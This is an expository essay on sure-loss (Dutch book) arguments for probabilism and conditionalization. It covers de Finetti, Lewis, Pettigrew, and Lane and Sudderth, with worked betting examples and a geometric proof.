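# Sure-loss theorems for Bayesian updating: Pettigrew, and Lane and Sudderth

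## Betting prices, beliefs and sure loss

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree, so a person can be 60 per cent confident of rain tomorrow. Bayesians hold that these degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the laws of probability at any one time and should change by conditionalizing when evidence arrives. A believer who conditionalizes on learning E takes as the new credence in A the ratio c(A and E)/c(E), where c stands for the credences held before learning E. A well-known argument for both demands is that anyone who breaks them will accept as fair each of several bets that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, or a sure loss.

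Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently developed the part of this argument that concerns a single time. Gillies gives the dates in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti, who said he had a complete account by April 1928, began publishing in 1930. Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, while de Finetti proved a theorem about it. David Lewis later built on de Finetti's theorem, using bets made at different times to extend the argument to changes of belief.

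### Credence as a price

A credence of 0.6 means little without some way of measuring it. Ramsey rejected introspection because firm beliefs often come with no feeling at all: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He chose to measure belief by action instead. A traveller who goes to the station is in effect betting that the train will run, and the odds a person will take on a bet show how strong the belief behind it is.

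Gillies describes the measurement as a game. Mr B names a number q for some event. Ms A then picks a stake S, and B pays her qS in return for S if the event occurs. If S is negative, the payments go the other way and B is betting against the event. B must name q before he knows the sign of S. If he knew he would be buying the bet, he would name a lower q, and if he knew he would be selling it, he would name a higher one. Because he does not know, he has to name the number he actually believes. A share dealer is in the same position when he must quote a single price without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

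An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain is equally willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket worth 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The buyer gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.60 if it doesn't, and the seller's position is the reverse. The agent acts as a bookie, who posts prices and must deal at them. The opponent is a gambler, who chooses the bets, their direction and their size. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* instead calls the opponent the "bookie".) The gambler needs to know the agent's prices but needs no private knowledge of the weather.

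This relies on two idealizations. The first is that money matters in proportion to its amount, which is roughly true when the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth. The second is that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. This can fail, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of someone who has 4 dollars, needs 2 for the bus, and might happily risk 2 on either of two wagers but refuse to risk all 4. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) reports that de Finetti called the second assumption "rigidity with respect to risk" and thought it strictly false, but close enough to the truth here because the proofs of the probability laws combine at most three small bets. The mathematics doesn't settle whether a disposition to lose bets shows anything about a person's rationality.

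### The theorem for bets made at one time

Suppose the agent posts 0.6 for rain and also 0.6 for no rain. The gambler sells the agent one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains, even though each purchase was fair at the agent's own prices. If both prices had been 0.4, the gambler would have bought the two tickets for 0.80 and collected 1, again gaining 0.20 for certain. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

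Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the general definition. Credences are incoherent if there is a finite set of wagers, each of them fair in the agent's eyes, whose net payoff is a loss in every possible future; otherwise they are coherent. Coherence is therefore always relative to a class of bets, and the class here is finitely many bets, all of them made at one time and at the posted prices. De Finetti's theorem is that prices are coherent against this class exactly when they are finitely additive probabilities, which means that they satisfy these conditions:

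- no event has a price below 0;
- an event that is certain to happen has a price of 1;
- if A and B cannot both happen, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B.

Each violation lets a gambler make a sure profit. An agent with a negative price for A will pay someone to take a ticket that could never have cost its holder anything. An agent who prices a certainty at 0.9 will accept 0.90 for a ticket that is bound to pay 1. For the third condition, Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookie who charges one ounce of gold for a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and one ounce for the same contract on Molly, but will give four ounces for a contract that pays a pound if either wins. A gambler buys the two single contracts for two ounces and sells the bookie the combined one for four. If Stewball or Molly wins, the pound the gambler receives on the single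 contract covers the pound owed on the combined one, and if neither wins, nobody owes anything. The gambler keeps two ounces either way, and can repeat the trades because this bookie deals in any quantity.

The converse, that prices which obey the conditions are safe, matters just as much. If every set of prices were open to a sure loss, exposure to one would be no reason to prefer the probabilistic kind. The proof is short. Take a partition, which is a list of events of which exactly one must occur, and let the agent's prices for them be q₁, …, qₙ, adding up to 1. The gambler chooses any stakes S₁, …, Sₙ. If event i occurs, the gambler's gain is

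Gᵢ = (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) − Sᵢ.

The gambler's expected gain by the agent's own prices is the sum of the gains, each multiplied by its own qᵢ. The first part of the gains contributes q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ, because the q's sum to 1, and the second part subtracts the same amount, so the expected gain is 0. Since the q's are also non-negative, this is a weighted average of the gains, and a weighted average of positive numbers cannot be 0. Hence at least one outcome leaves the gambler with no profit. The same argument applies to any finite package of bets on events made up of cells of the partition, since each such bet has an expected gain of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the converse to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

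The result has two limits. First, "every outcome" means every outcome on some agreed list. If the list includes possibilities that the agent has already excluded, an agent who posts 0.9 for something already known to be true can satisfy the formal conditions and still be certain to lose. Second, coherence is a weak requirement. Prices of 0.6 and 0.4 for rain and no rain are coherent, and so are 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the sky looks like.

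### Called-off bets

Evidence enters through bets that depend on it. Let E be the event that the barometer falls overnight. Suppose the agent has credence 0.4 that it falls and the day is rainy, 0.1 that it falls and the day is dry, 0.2 that it does not fall and the day is rainy, and 0.3 that it does not fall and the day is dry. These four cases form a partition. The agent's credence in rain is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the credence in E is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The conditional probability of rain given E is c(rain|E) = c(rain and E)/c(E) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Similarly, c(rain|not E) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

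The ratio is also the price of a called-off bet on rain given E, a ticket that the agent buys or sells today. If the barometer falls, the ticket pays 1 for rain and nothing for a dry day; otherwise, the seller refunds the price. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. An agent can assemble one from two ordinary tickets. The first pays 1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and costs 0.40. The second pays 0.80 if the barometer does not fall, and costs 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. Together they cost 0.80, which the agent gets back if the barometer does not fall, so the pair is equivalent to a called-off bet at a price of 0.80.

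An agent who posts any other price for the called-off bet is open to a sure loss. Suppose the agent posts 0.70. The gambler then makes three deals today. He sells the agent, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the barometer falls and it rains. He buys the called-off ticket from the agent for 0.70. He also buys from the agent, for 0.35, a ticket that pays 0.70 if the barometer falls. The agent's gains and losses are as follows.

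| Outcome | Ticket bought on "falls and rains" | Called-off ticket sold | Ticket sold on "falls" | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, rain | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Falls, dry | −0.40 | +0.70 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Does not fall | −0.40 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

The loss equals c(rain and E) minus the product of the called-off price and c(E), here 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.50. If the called-off price is too high instead of too low, the gambler reverses all three deals. Gillies proves in general that, to be coherent, the called-off price c(A|E) must satisfy c(A|E) × c(E) = c(A and E). Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are standard in mathematics, used this equation as a definition. In the betting framework it is a theorem, because the agent could have posted the called-off price without considering the other two prices.

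### Tomorrow's prices

The agent posts all the prices so far, including the 0.80, today, before looking at the barometer. Suppose the barometer falls overnight, and in the morning the agent posts 0.50 for rain and 0.50 for no rain. Conditionalizing would have required 0.80 for rain, but each day's prices are coherent, so no package of bets made at a single time guarantees the agent a loss. The called-off price c(A|E) and the price of A after E are for different transactions on different days, and de Finetti's theorem requires only that the later price fit with the other prices posted the same day.

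An argument for conditionalizing therefore needs bets on both days and something to connect the days. Skyrms connects them with an updating rule that the agent announces in advance, which assigns a new set of prices to each possible observation. Coherence is then a property of today's prices and the rule taken together.

Two bodies of work develop this idea in different settings. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, works with a finite set of propositions. The agent will learn exactly one member of a partition, with certainty, and has a plan or disposition that determines which new credences are allowed in response to each member. Pettigrew asks which plans expose the agent to a sure loss, and in particular what happens if a plan allows more than one response to the same evidence. The statisticians Lane and Sudderth (1985) study prediction in *Coherent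 Predictions are Strategic*. Their bookie will observe a quantity x and then a quantity y, which may take values in any sets. He posts odds P on the pair (x, y), and for each possible x he posts odds q(x) on y. They prove that he can avoid a sure loss if and only if P is a finitely additive probability and averaging the q(x) over the possible values of x gives back P. In the barometer example, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the credence in rain.

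### Infinitely many outcomes

The words "finitely additive" matter when the sets of observations are arbitrary, because they can then be infinite. A finitely additive probability obeys the addition rule for any finite number of mutually exclusive events. A countably additive probability also obeys it for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, so the probability that one of them occurs is the infinite sum of their separate probabilities. The two notions are equivalent on a finite set of propositions like Pettigrew's.

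A fair lottery over the positive whole numbers is possible under finite additivity alone but not under countable additivity. Every number must have the same probability p. If p were above 0, the probabilities of finitely many numbers would add up to more than 1; with p = 0.01, 101 numbers are enough. So p must be 0. Countable additivity then makes the probability that some number wins 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, when it should be 1. Finite additivity lets every finite set of numbers have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1. De Finetti thought it wrong for an axiom to forbid such a lottery, and this was one of his reasons for rejecting countable additivity as a general rule, though Howson notes that he was willing to use it where he found it useful. Kolmogorov adopted countable additivity for expedience and admitted that its empirical meaning was almost impossible to explain.

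Whether betting arguments require countable additivity or only finite additivity depends on which packages of bets are allowed. An agent who prices every ticket in the fair lottery at 0 will give away one ticket on each number. If a gambler takes them all, some number wins and the agent owes 1. If he can take only finitely many, another number may win and the agent loses nothing, so these prices are coherent against finite packages. Allowing every infinite package is too strict, because even countably additive credences that look sensible can then lead to a sure loss. The philosopher Vann McGee showed this with an infinite series of bets on the tosses of a fair coin, each with an expected profit of 1 for the agent, that together lose 1 on every possible sequence of heads and tails. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, attributes the loss to the stakes, which grow without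 limit (3, then 12, then 32, then 80). If the only infinite packages allowed are those whose running totals stay within a fixed bound, countably additive prices avoid sure loss but merely finitely additive ones do not. This restriction is reasonable, but the agent must still settle infinitely many bets, which de Finetti's criterion never requires.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, state de Finetti's criterion as the absence of a uniform sure loss, meaning a loss of at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome. A finite package of bets on events has only finitely many possible payoffs, so any sure loss from it is uniform. A sure loss from more general gambles may not be. In the fair lottery, for example, a contract that pays 1/n if number n wins has a fair price of 0, because for any positive sum, only finitely many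 winning numbers give a larger payoff. An agent who sells the contract for 0 loses money in every outcome, but this does not violate the criterion because the loss can be arbitrarily small.

Ordinary betting prices also fail to determine the price of a called-off bet when its condition E has probability 0. If c(E) = 0, then c(A and E) = 0 too, so the equation c(A|E) × c(E) = c(A and E) holds whatever value c(A|E) has. Some writers add further rules to keep such prices within sensible limits. Schervish and colleagues do not call the odd prices incoherent, because an agent who values E at 0 is already committed, through ordinary bets, to every called-off bet that the extra rules would forbid. When x can take infinitely many values, each value may well have probability 0, and a bookie like Lane and Sudderth's then cannot obtain q(x) by dividing one of today's prices by another.

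## The sure-loss theorem for updating plans

A gambler who knows today what price the agent will post tomorrow can exploit any difference between that price and today's price for the called-off bet. David Lewis worked out how to do this in a handout for a Princeton seminar in 1972. Teller published the argument with Lewis's permission in *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), crediting Lewis with everything but the presentation. Lewis's handout did not appear in print until the late 1990s.

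### Lewis's strategy

Suppose a committee will decide tonight whether to endorse a bill, and parliament will vote on the bill next week. Let E be the event that the committee endorses the bill, and A the event that the bill passes. Today the agent has credence 0.3 that both happen, 0.2 that the committee endorses the bill but the bill fails, 0.1 that the bill passes without the endorsement, and 0.4 that neither happens. So c(E) = 0.5 and c(A|E) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The agent's credence in A is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the agent plans to keep posting 0.4 for A tomorrow even if the committee endorses the bill.

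Today the gambler sells the agent a called-off ticket on A given E for 0.60 and, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if E occurs. Both deals are fair at the agent's prices. If the committee then endorses the bill, he returns tomorrow and buys from the agent, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the bill passes. Otherwise he does nothing more. The agent's gains and losses are as follows.

| Outcome | Called-off ticket bought | Side bet on E | Ticket on A sold tomorrow | Net |
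|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed, passes | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Endorsed, fails | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Not endorsed | 0 | −0.10 | no deal | −0.10 |

If the committee endorses the bill, the agent has in effect bought a ticket on A for 0.60 and sold it for 0.40, losing 0.20 whether or not the bill passes. Without an endorsement, the agent would break even on these trades, so the side bet is needed to guarantee a loss. It pays the agent 0.10 if the committee endorses the bill and costs the agent 0.10 if it doesn't, so the agent loses 0.10 either way.

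The general calculation is no harder. Let q be the price that the agent plans to post for A after learning E, and suppose q is below c(A|E). The gap between them is g = c(A|E) − q. The gambler sells the agent the called-off ticket and a side bet that pays g if E occurs, which costs g × c(E). If E occurs, the agent loses g on the round trip, collects g from the side bet, and is left having paid for the side bet. If E does not occur, the agent has again paid for the side bet and received nothing. The loss is therefore the same in every outcome:

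[c(A|E) − q] × c(E).

If q is above c(A|E), the gambler reverses every deal and the agent loses (q − c(A|E)) × c(E). In the earlier barometer example, the agent had to post 0.80 for rain to conditionalize but posted 0.50. If the gambler knew beforehand that the agent would do this, the agent loses 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The factor c(E) makes the loss small when the evidence is improbable. With the same gap of 0.20 and a c(E) of 0.01, the agent loses only 0.002. But the gambler can multiply all his stakes by a hundred, so the size of a loss means little without a limit on the stakes, and the theorem concerns only whether there is a loss.

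One might object that the agent regards these deals as merely fair and so has no positive reason to accept them. Skyrms answers this by having the gambler pay a small premium on each trade. A called-off ticket consists of two ordinary tickets, so the strategy needs at most four trades. With a premium of 0.01 on each, the agent strictly prefers every trade to doing nothing, but still loses 0.06 if the committee endorses the bill and 0.07 if it doesn't.

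The gambler needs to know the agent's plan. Suppose the agent has none, and the gambler only guesses that tomorrow's price will be low. He makes the same two deals today, and after the endorsement the agent decides on a price of 0.80. The third deal would now give the agent a profit of 0.20 on the round trip and 0.10 on the side bet. The gambler can decline it, but then he holds two bets that he may lose. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* states generally that merely choosing new credences after learning something, by whatever method, exposes nobody to a sure loss. It attributes the exposure to updating by a rule specified in advance. Skyrms's gambler knows the agent's rule, so he can plan different later bets for different observations.

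### Pettigrew's framework

Pettigrew restates Lewis's result in terms of decisions instead of posted prices. The agent has credences in a finite set of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not". A possible world, in this setting, is a consistent way of making each of these propositions true or false. The prior c and every posterior are probabilities, so no finite package of bets made on a single day can guarantee the agent a loss. The evidence is one member of a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, learned with certainty, as when someone reads a bathroom scale or counts the spots on a ladybird. (Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that the theorems fail if an agent might learn either of two different propositions that are consistent with each other.)

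An updating rule is deterministic if it allows exactly one posterior, cᵢ, for each piece of evidence Eᵢ. This section covers only deterministic rules; rules that allow several posteriors behave differently.

Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist called Condi, who knows that a hurricane has just hit one of four towns. Her credences are 0.60 for Panama City, 0.20 for Pensacola, 0.15 for Mobile and 0.05 for Biloxi. She is about to ask a friend whether the hurricane hit Florida, where Panama City and Pensacola are. If she conditionalizes and the friend says yes, her credences will become 0.75 for Panama City and 0.25 for Pensacola, because 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the friend says no, they will become 0.75 for Mobile and 0.25 for Biloxi. Suppose her rule instead gives 0.70 and 0.30 in each case.

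A decision problem is a set of options, such as buying a ticket or declining it, from which the agent must choose one. Pettigrew assumes that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to the credences held at the time. He also keeps the earlier idealization that money matters in proportion to its amount, which he needs because the argument adds together the results of different decisions.

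Condi's rule can now cost her money. Before she makes the call, a gambler offers her a ticket for 0.74 that pays 1 if the hurricane hit Panama City or Mobile. Her credence that it did is 0.75, so she must buy. After the call, he offers her 0.71 for the ticket. Her credence is now 0.70, whether the friend said yes or no, so she must sell. She loses 0.03 wherever the hurricane hit, and she would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

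Pettigrew calls this a strong Dutch strategy. His definition involves two decision problems, one for each time. The prior requires the agent to choose option A from the first, and every posterior that the rule allows requires the agent to choose option X from the second. But the first problem also includes an option B, and the second an option Y, and choosing B and Y would have left the agent better off in every possible world than choosing A and X. For Condi, A is buying, B is refusing to buy, X is selling, and Y is refusing to sell.

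A weak Dutch strategy allows the second decision problem to depend on what the agent has learned. Under such a strategy, the agent's choices never do better than the alternatives and do worse in at least one world. Lewis's construction without the side bet is an example, since the agent loses 0.20 if the committee endorses the bill and otherwise breaks even.

### The theorem, with two corrections

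In the 2019 preprint, Pettigrew's Theorem 1, which he credits to de Finetti, has two directions. A deterministic rule that fails to conditionalize on the agent's prior exposes the agent to a strong Dutch strategy, while a rule that does conditionalize does not expose the agent even to a weak one. Neither direction is true as stated, but each needs only a small repair.

The problem with the first is that a strong Dutch strategy, by definition, uses the same second decision problem whatever the evidence turns out to be. That worked against Condi because her price for the ticket was going to fall to 0.70 after either answer. It cannot work against an agent who never updates. Suppose the agent with the bill keeps every credence the same whatever the committee does. A has a strictly higher expected value than B on the prior, and X has a strictly higher expected value than Y on the posterior. Since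 the posterior is the prior, A and X together have a higher expected value on the prior than B and Y together, so B and Y together cannot be better in every world. An agent who ignores all evidence is therefore safe from a strong Dutch strategy as Pettigrew defines it, despite clearly failing to conditionalize.

The same reasoning covers less extreme cases. Suppose the agent moves every credence only halfway to the value conditionalizing would give, so that the credence in A goes from 0.4 to 0.5 after an endorsement and to 0.3 without one. The prior is then an equal mixture of the two posteriors, so if the agent would prefer X to Y under both posteriors, it also prefers X to Y under the prior. A gambler who must make the same offer whatever the evidence therefore cannot exploit an agent whose posteriors average to the prior.

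The published version of the paper keeps the preprint's mistaken definition, which allows only a single second decision problem in a strong strategy. This rules out Lewis's strategy, which offers a trade after an endorsement and none otherwise. The definition is easy to correct by letting the second decision problem vary with the evidence, as it already does in Pettigrew's definition of a weak strategy and in Skyrms's account. Lewis's strategy then takes 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 from the agent who never updates and 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the agent who updates halfway. From here on, "strong Dutch strategy" has this corrected meaning.

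The second direction fails for evidence to which the prior gives credence 0. The ratio c(A and E)/c(E) is then undefined, and in the preprint a rule counts as conditionalizing if it gives the right posterior whenever c(Eᵢ) is above 0. But suppose the agent gives credence 0 to some Eᵢ and plans to have only 0.9 credence in it after learning it. If Eᵢ does turn up, a gambler can buy from the agent, for a little over 0.90, a ticket that pays 1 if Eᵢ is true. The agent loses almost 0.10 in every world where Eᵢ holds, and nobody bets in the other worlds. This is a weak Dutch strategy against a rule that counts as conditionalizing in the preprint. The published version does correct this error, by distinguishing rules for which all the evidence has positive prior credence from those for which some may not.

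With both repairs, the theorem for a prior c and a deterministic rule has three parts:

- If some posterior cᵢ differs from c(·|Eᵢ), the credences given by the ratio formula, for an Eᵢ with c(Eᵢ) above 0, then the agent is open to a strong Dutch strategy.
- If every cᵢ equals c(·|Eᵢ) whenever c(Eᵢ) is above 0, the agent is not open to a strong Dutch strategy.
- If, in addition, every c(Eᵢ) is above 0, the agent is not open to a weak one either.

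Lewis's construction proves the first part, with small premiums added so that the agent strictly prefers each trade.

The theorem puts almost no constraint on how an agent plans to respond to evidence with a prior credence of 0. An agent who is certain that the committee will not meet tonight may plan that, if she learns it did meet, she will conclude that the bill will pass, or that it will fail, or anything else consistent with the meeting. No strong Dutch strategy can exploit any of these plans, and no weak one can if the agent also plans to be certain of the evidence. This exemption looks minor in a finite setting, and Skyrms assumes that every possible observation has positive probability. It matters much more when an observation can take infinitely many values.

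### Why conditionalizers are safe

Skyrms has a quick argument for the other direction. If the agent conditionalizes, the price of A tomorrow after learning E will equal today's price for the called-off bet on A given E. The gambler can therefore replace any bet he intends to make tomorrow if E occurs with a called-off bet today that has the same payoff in every outcome. So betting on both days achieves nothing he couldn't achieve by betting today alone. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that an agent whose prices today are probabilities cannot suffer a sure loss from finitely many bets made today.

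We can also state the argument in terms of expected value, as Pettigrew does in a more general proof. Let a(w) be the amount by which the agent's first choice beats the alternative in world w, and let bᵢ(w) be the corresponding amount for the choice made after learning Eᵢ. Either amount can be negative in some worlds. The agent chooses by expected utility, so the sum of c(w)a(w) over all worlds is positive, and for each i the sum of cᵢ(w)bᵢ(w) over all worlds is positive.

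Now multiply the sum for each i by c(Eᵢ), and add up the results. Because the agent conditionalizes, c(Eᵢ)cᵢ(w) equals c(w) for worlds in Eᵢ and 0 for worlds outside it. The total is therefore the prior expectation of whatever the second choice brings in the world that turns out to be actual. Adding the first decision gives

Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w)[a(w) + bᵢ(w)] > 0.

If the agent's two choices did no better than the alternatives in any world, no term in this sum could be positive. So the agent does better than the alternatives in at least one world, which rules out both weak and strong Dutch strategies. If some c(Eᵢ) is 0, the worlds in that Eᵢ have no weight in the sum, so the agent can lose in them without making the sum negative. This is why the weak strategy in the previous section is possible.

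In the bill example, an agent who conditionalizes will post 0.60 for A after an endorsement. If the gambler makes the same offers as before, the round trip costs the agent nothing and only the side bet remains. This is an ordinary bet at even odds, in which the agent gains 0.10 if the committee endorses the bill and loses 0.10 if it doesn't.

### A geometric proof

In his proof, Lewis finds one proposition and one piece of evidence for which the plan departs from conditionalization, and builds bets around them. Pettigrew gave another proof in a 2018 blog post, *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*, written as he began work on what became his short book *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020). He treats the prior and the whole plan as a single point in space and uses that point's position to find the bets.

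Write the prior and the posteriors in one long list,

L = (c, c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where each entry stands for all the credences in that function, written out as numbers. Next, form a similar list for each possible world w. Suppose w is a world in which Eᵢ is true. Take L, and put the truth values at w (1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one) in place of the prior c and in place of the i-th posterior cᵢ. Leave the other posteriors as they are. Call the result L_w.

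The other posteriors stay the same in L_w because they have no bearing on what happens in w. If Eᵢ is true, the agent will never adopt the posterior planned for some other Eⱼ, and the gambler will never make the bets he planned for that posterior. The difference between L_w and L is 0 in the entries for those posteriors, just as the payoff from those bets is 0.

The proof turns on whether L is a weighted average of the lists L_w, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Let λ_w be the weight on L_w. In the first place of the list, the average has to reproduce c. Applied to the proposition that is true in w and nowhere else, this requires λ_w = c(w), so there is no freedom in choosing the weights. In the place of the i-th posterior, worlds where Eᵢ is true contribute the truth value of X, and all the others contribute cᵢ(X). The average there is

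c(X and Eᵢ) + [1 − c(Eᵢ)] × cᵢ(X).

For this to equal cᵢ(X), we need

c(Eᵢ) × cᵢ(X) = c(X and Eᵢ).

So L is a weighted average of the L_w exactly when this equation holds for every i and every X. If c(Eᵢ) > 0, dividing both sides by it gives the conditionalizing formula. If c(Eᵢ) = 0, both sides are 0 for any value of cᵢ(X), which is why evidence with prior probability zero is exempt.

For the bill, three entries are enough to see the problem.

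| Entry | Agent's list | A and E true | E true, A false | E false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence today in "A and E" | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence today in E | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planned credence in A after E | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first two rows fix the weights on the last three columns at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The average in the bottom row is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, but the agent's list has 0.4. With a planned credence of q, the average would be 0.3 + 0.5q, which equals q only if q is 0.6.

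It remains to get from a point outside the set of averages to a set of bets. The weighted averages of the L_w form a solid shape with flat sides (a convex hull). If L lies outside it, there is a point P in the shape that is nearest to L, at some distance d above 0. Let S be the difference L − P. The plane through P at right angles to S separates L from the shape: L is on one side, and every L_w is on the plane or on the other side. It follows that for every world w,

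S · (L_w − L) ≤ −d²,

where the dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

The left-hand side is the agent's total payoff from a collection of bets. Each number in S is a stake, and each number in L is the price at which the agent will trade at the relevant time. A stake s on X at price c(X) brings the agent s × (1 − c(X)) if X is true and s × (0 − c(X)) if it is false. If w is in Eᵢ, only the entries in the place of the prior and those in the place of cᵢ contribute. The first are today's bets, and the second are the bets the gambler makes after the agent learns Eᵢ. The agent considers each set fair when it is offered, but together they lose the agent at least d² in every world.

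To make the agent strictly prefer them, the gambler can add a payment of d²/3 to each day's bets. The agent is then still down by at least d²/3 in every world, so this is a strong Dutch strategy. Pettigrew's own version uses a payment that varies from world to world, to the same effect. (His statement of the theorem in the post has the agent's choices doing better than the alternatives, but the proof shows, as it should, that they do worse.)

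In the table, the direction from the nearest average to the agent's list is proportional to the stakes 1, −0.4 and −1. The agent therefore buys a ticket on "A and E" for 0.30 and sells, for 0.20, a ticket that pays 0.40 if E is true. After learning E, the agent sells a ticket on A for 0.40. If E is false, the agent has paid 0.30 and received 0.20, a loss of 0.10. If E is true, the loss is the same, because the 0.40 received for the ticket on A cancels the 0.40 paid out on the second ticket, and the ticket on "A and E" covers any payment on A. These are Lewis's bets in a slightly different form. His ticket paying 0.60 if E is false and his side bet paying 0.20 if E is true together amount to 0.60 for certain minus a ticket paying 0.40 if E is true.

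In this example, the geometry only recovers what Lewis had already found. Pettigrew prefers it because it still works when the agent has credences in only some of the relevant propositions. He illustrates this with bets made at one time. Suppose someone has credence 1 in a tautology, 0.4 in A and 0.7 in "A and B", and no other credences. These credences violate none of the usual axioms, because the additivity axiom concerns propositions in which this person has no credence. A proof that goes through the axioms one at a time therefore gives no way to exploit them. But a gambler can sell this person a ticket on "A and B" for 0.70 and buy one on A for 0.40. The person then loses at least 0.30, since "A and B" is never true without A.

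Lewis's strategy has the same limitation, because it requires the agent to have prices today for E and for "A and E". Someone might be disposed to respond in a particular way to an experience without having the concepts to describe it beforehand. In that case c(A|E) does not exist, and Lewis's bets can't be made. The geometric argument still works with the credences the agent does have. The prior no longer fixes the weights λ_w, but any suitable weights supply the missing credences in E₁, …, Eₙ. The agent avoids a strong Dutch strategy only if those credences can be filled in so that the planned posteriors are the ones conditionalizing would give.

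### Plans, dispositions and actual updating

Philosophers often state the Bayesian norm as a requirement on what people actually do: if your credence in E was above 0 and E is all you have learned, your new credence in A should be c(A|E). Pettigrew calls this Actual Conditionalization. He distinguishes it from two norms that cover all the evidence you might have received. Plan Conditionalization, a name he takes from Kenny Easwaran, applies to the updating rule you endorse in advance. Dispositional Conditionalization applies to the rule you are disposed to follow, whether or not you have thought about it.

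An agent's plan for updating can differ from the agent's disposition to update. The agent with the bill might sincerely plan to move to 0.60 after an endorsement and yet be disposed to stay at 0.40 out of habit. In that case only the disposition is at fault. A gambler who wants the agent's money needs to know the disposition, because it determines the price the agent will offer tomorrow. An agent who has a bad plan but won't follow it loses no money through it. Pettigrew objects to such a plan because he holds that it is irrational to endorse something that would expose you to a sure loss if you carried it out. He also claims that it is irrational to be disposed to update in a way that exposes you to a sure loss. Both claims are further premises about rationality, since the theorem itself establishes only that the exposure exists.

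The theorem applies to a prior together with an updating rule, so it does not directly cover how someone actually updates. Someone who had a credence of 0.6 in A given E yesterday, and has a credence of 0.4 in A today after learning E, has violated Actual Conditionalization. But a gambler could have guaranteed a profit only if he had known yesterday that this would happen. Skyrms thinks much of the scepticism about the argument, including that of Ian Hacking, Henry Kyburg and David Christensen, comes from looking only at the pair of credences and ignoring the rule. He also accepts that Lewis's proof does not show that anyone must have an updating rule.

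Pettigrew describes three ways of getting from the norms about rules to the norm about behaviour. The most common one uses Plan Conditionalization and adds these premises:

- there is always a partition such that you know in advance that the strongest evidence you receive will be one of its members;
- if you know this, rationality requires you to plan how you would respond to each member;
- if you have made such a plan, rationality requires you to follow it when the evidence arrives.

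If all three premises are true, a rational person will plan to conditionalize and will carry out that plan. But each premise has critics. Miriam Schoenfield, Jonathan Weisberg, Aaron Bronfman and Bas van Fraassen have rejected the one about partitions, and van Fraassen has also denied that rationality requires people to plan.

Pettigrew himself rejects the requirement to follow through because, as he argues in his 2018 post, people can change their minds about their priors. Suppose the agent planned to post 0.60 after an endorsement, but overnight comes to think that yesterday's credences gave far too much weight to what committees do. The committee endorses the bill and the agent posts 0.40. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in this, so he prefers to state the Bayesian norm as one about plans. The Dutch strategy argument gives no grounds for disagreeing with him, because the agent still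 planned to conditionalize when the gambler had to make his first bets, and the gambler could not have known that the agent would abandon the plan. This makes the norm much less demanding, since it allows people to depart from conditionalizing whenever they have reconsidered the prior.

Actual Conditionalization can also be derived from dispositions. If everyone has updating dispositions, then anyone who actually fails to conditionalize must be manifesting a disposition not to conditionalize, which Dispositional Conditionalization forbids. This argument does not need the requirements to make plans and stick to them. But it assumes that every change of credence in response to evidence comes from a disposition that already settled yesterday which posterior each piece of evidence would produce. It is not obvious that someone who changes their mind overnight for reasons unrelated to the evidence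 has such a disposition.

The remaining argument does not assume that the person had any plan or disposition. It requires only that people update as if they were following a rule that they could rationally have endorsed or been disposed to follow. If the only permissible rules are those that conditionalize, then a person who moves from 0.6 to 0.4 has updated in a way that no permissible rule allows, and has made a mistake even if no gambler could have predicted the move. How much this requirement rules out depends on how many rules are permissible, and every rule considered so far has allowed exactly one response to each piece of evidence.

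## Plans that allow more than one response to the evidence

The theorem for updating plans covers only deterministic rules. Pettigrew calls the demand that every rule be deterministic "Deterministic Updating", and he can find no good reason for it. People often make plans that leave a choice open. In *A note on deterministic updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for conditionalization*, Pettigrew (2020) gives the example of someone who plans, if it rains on Saturday, either to do the laundry or to darn some socks. This plan doesn't seem irrational, and a plan for changing one's credences could leave a similar choice.

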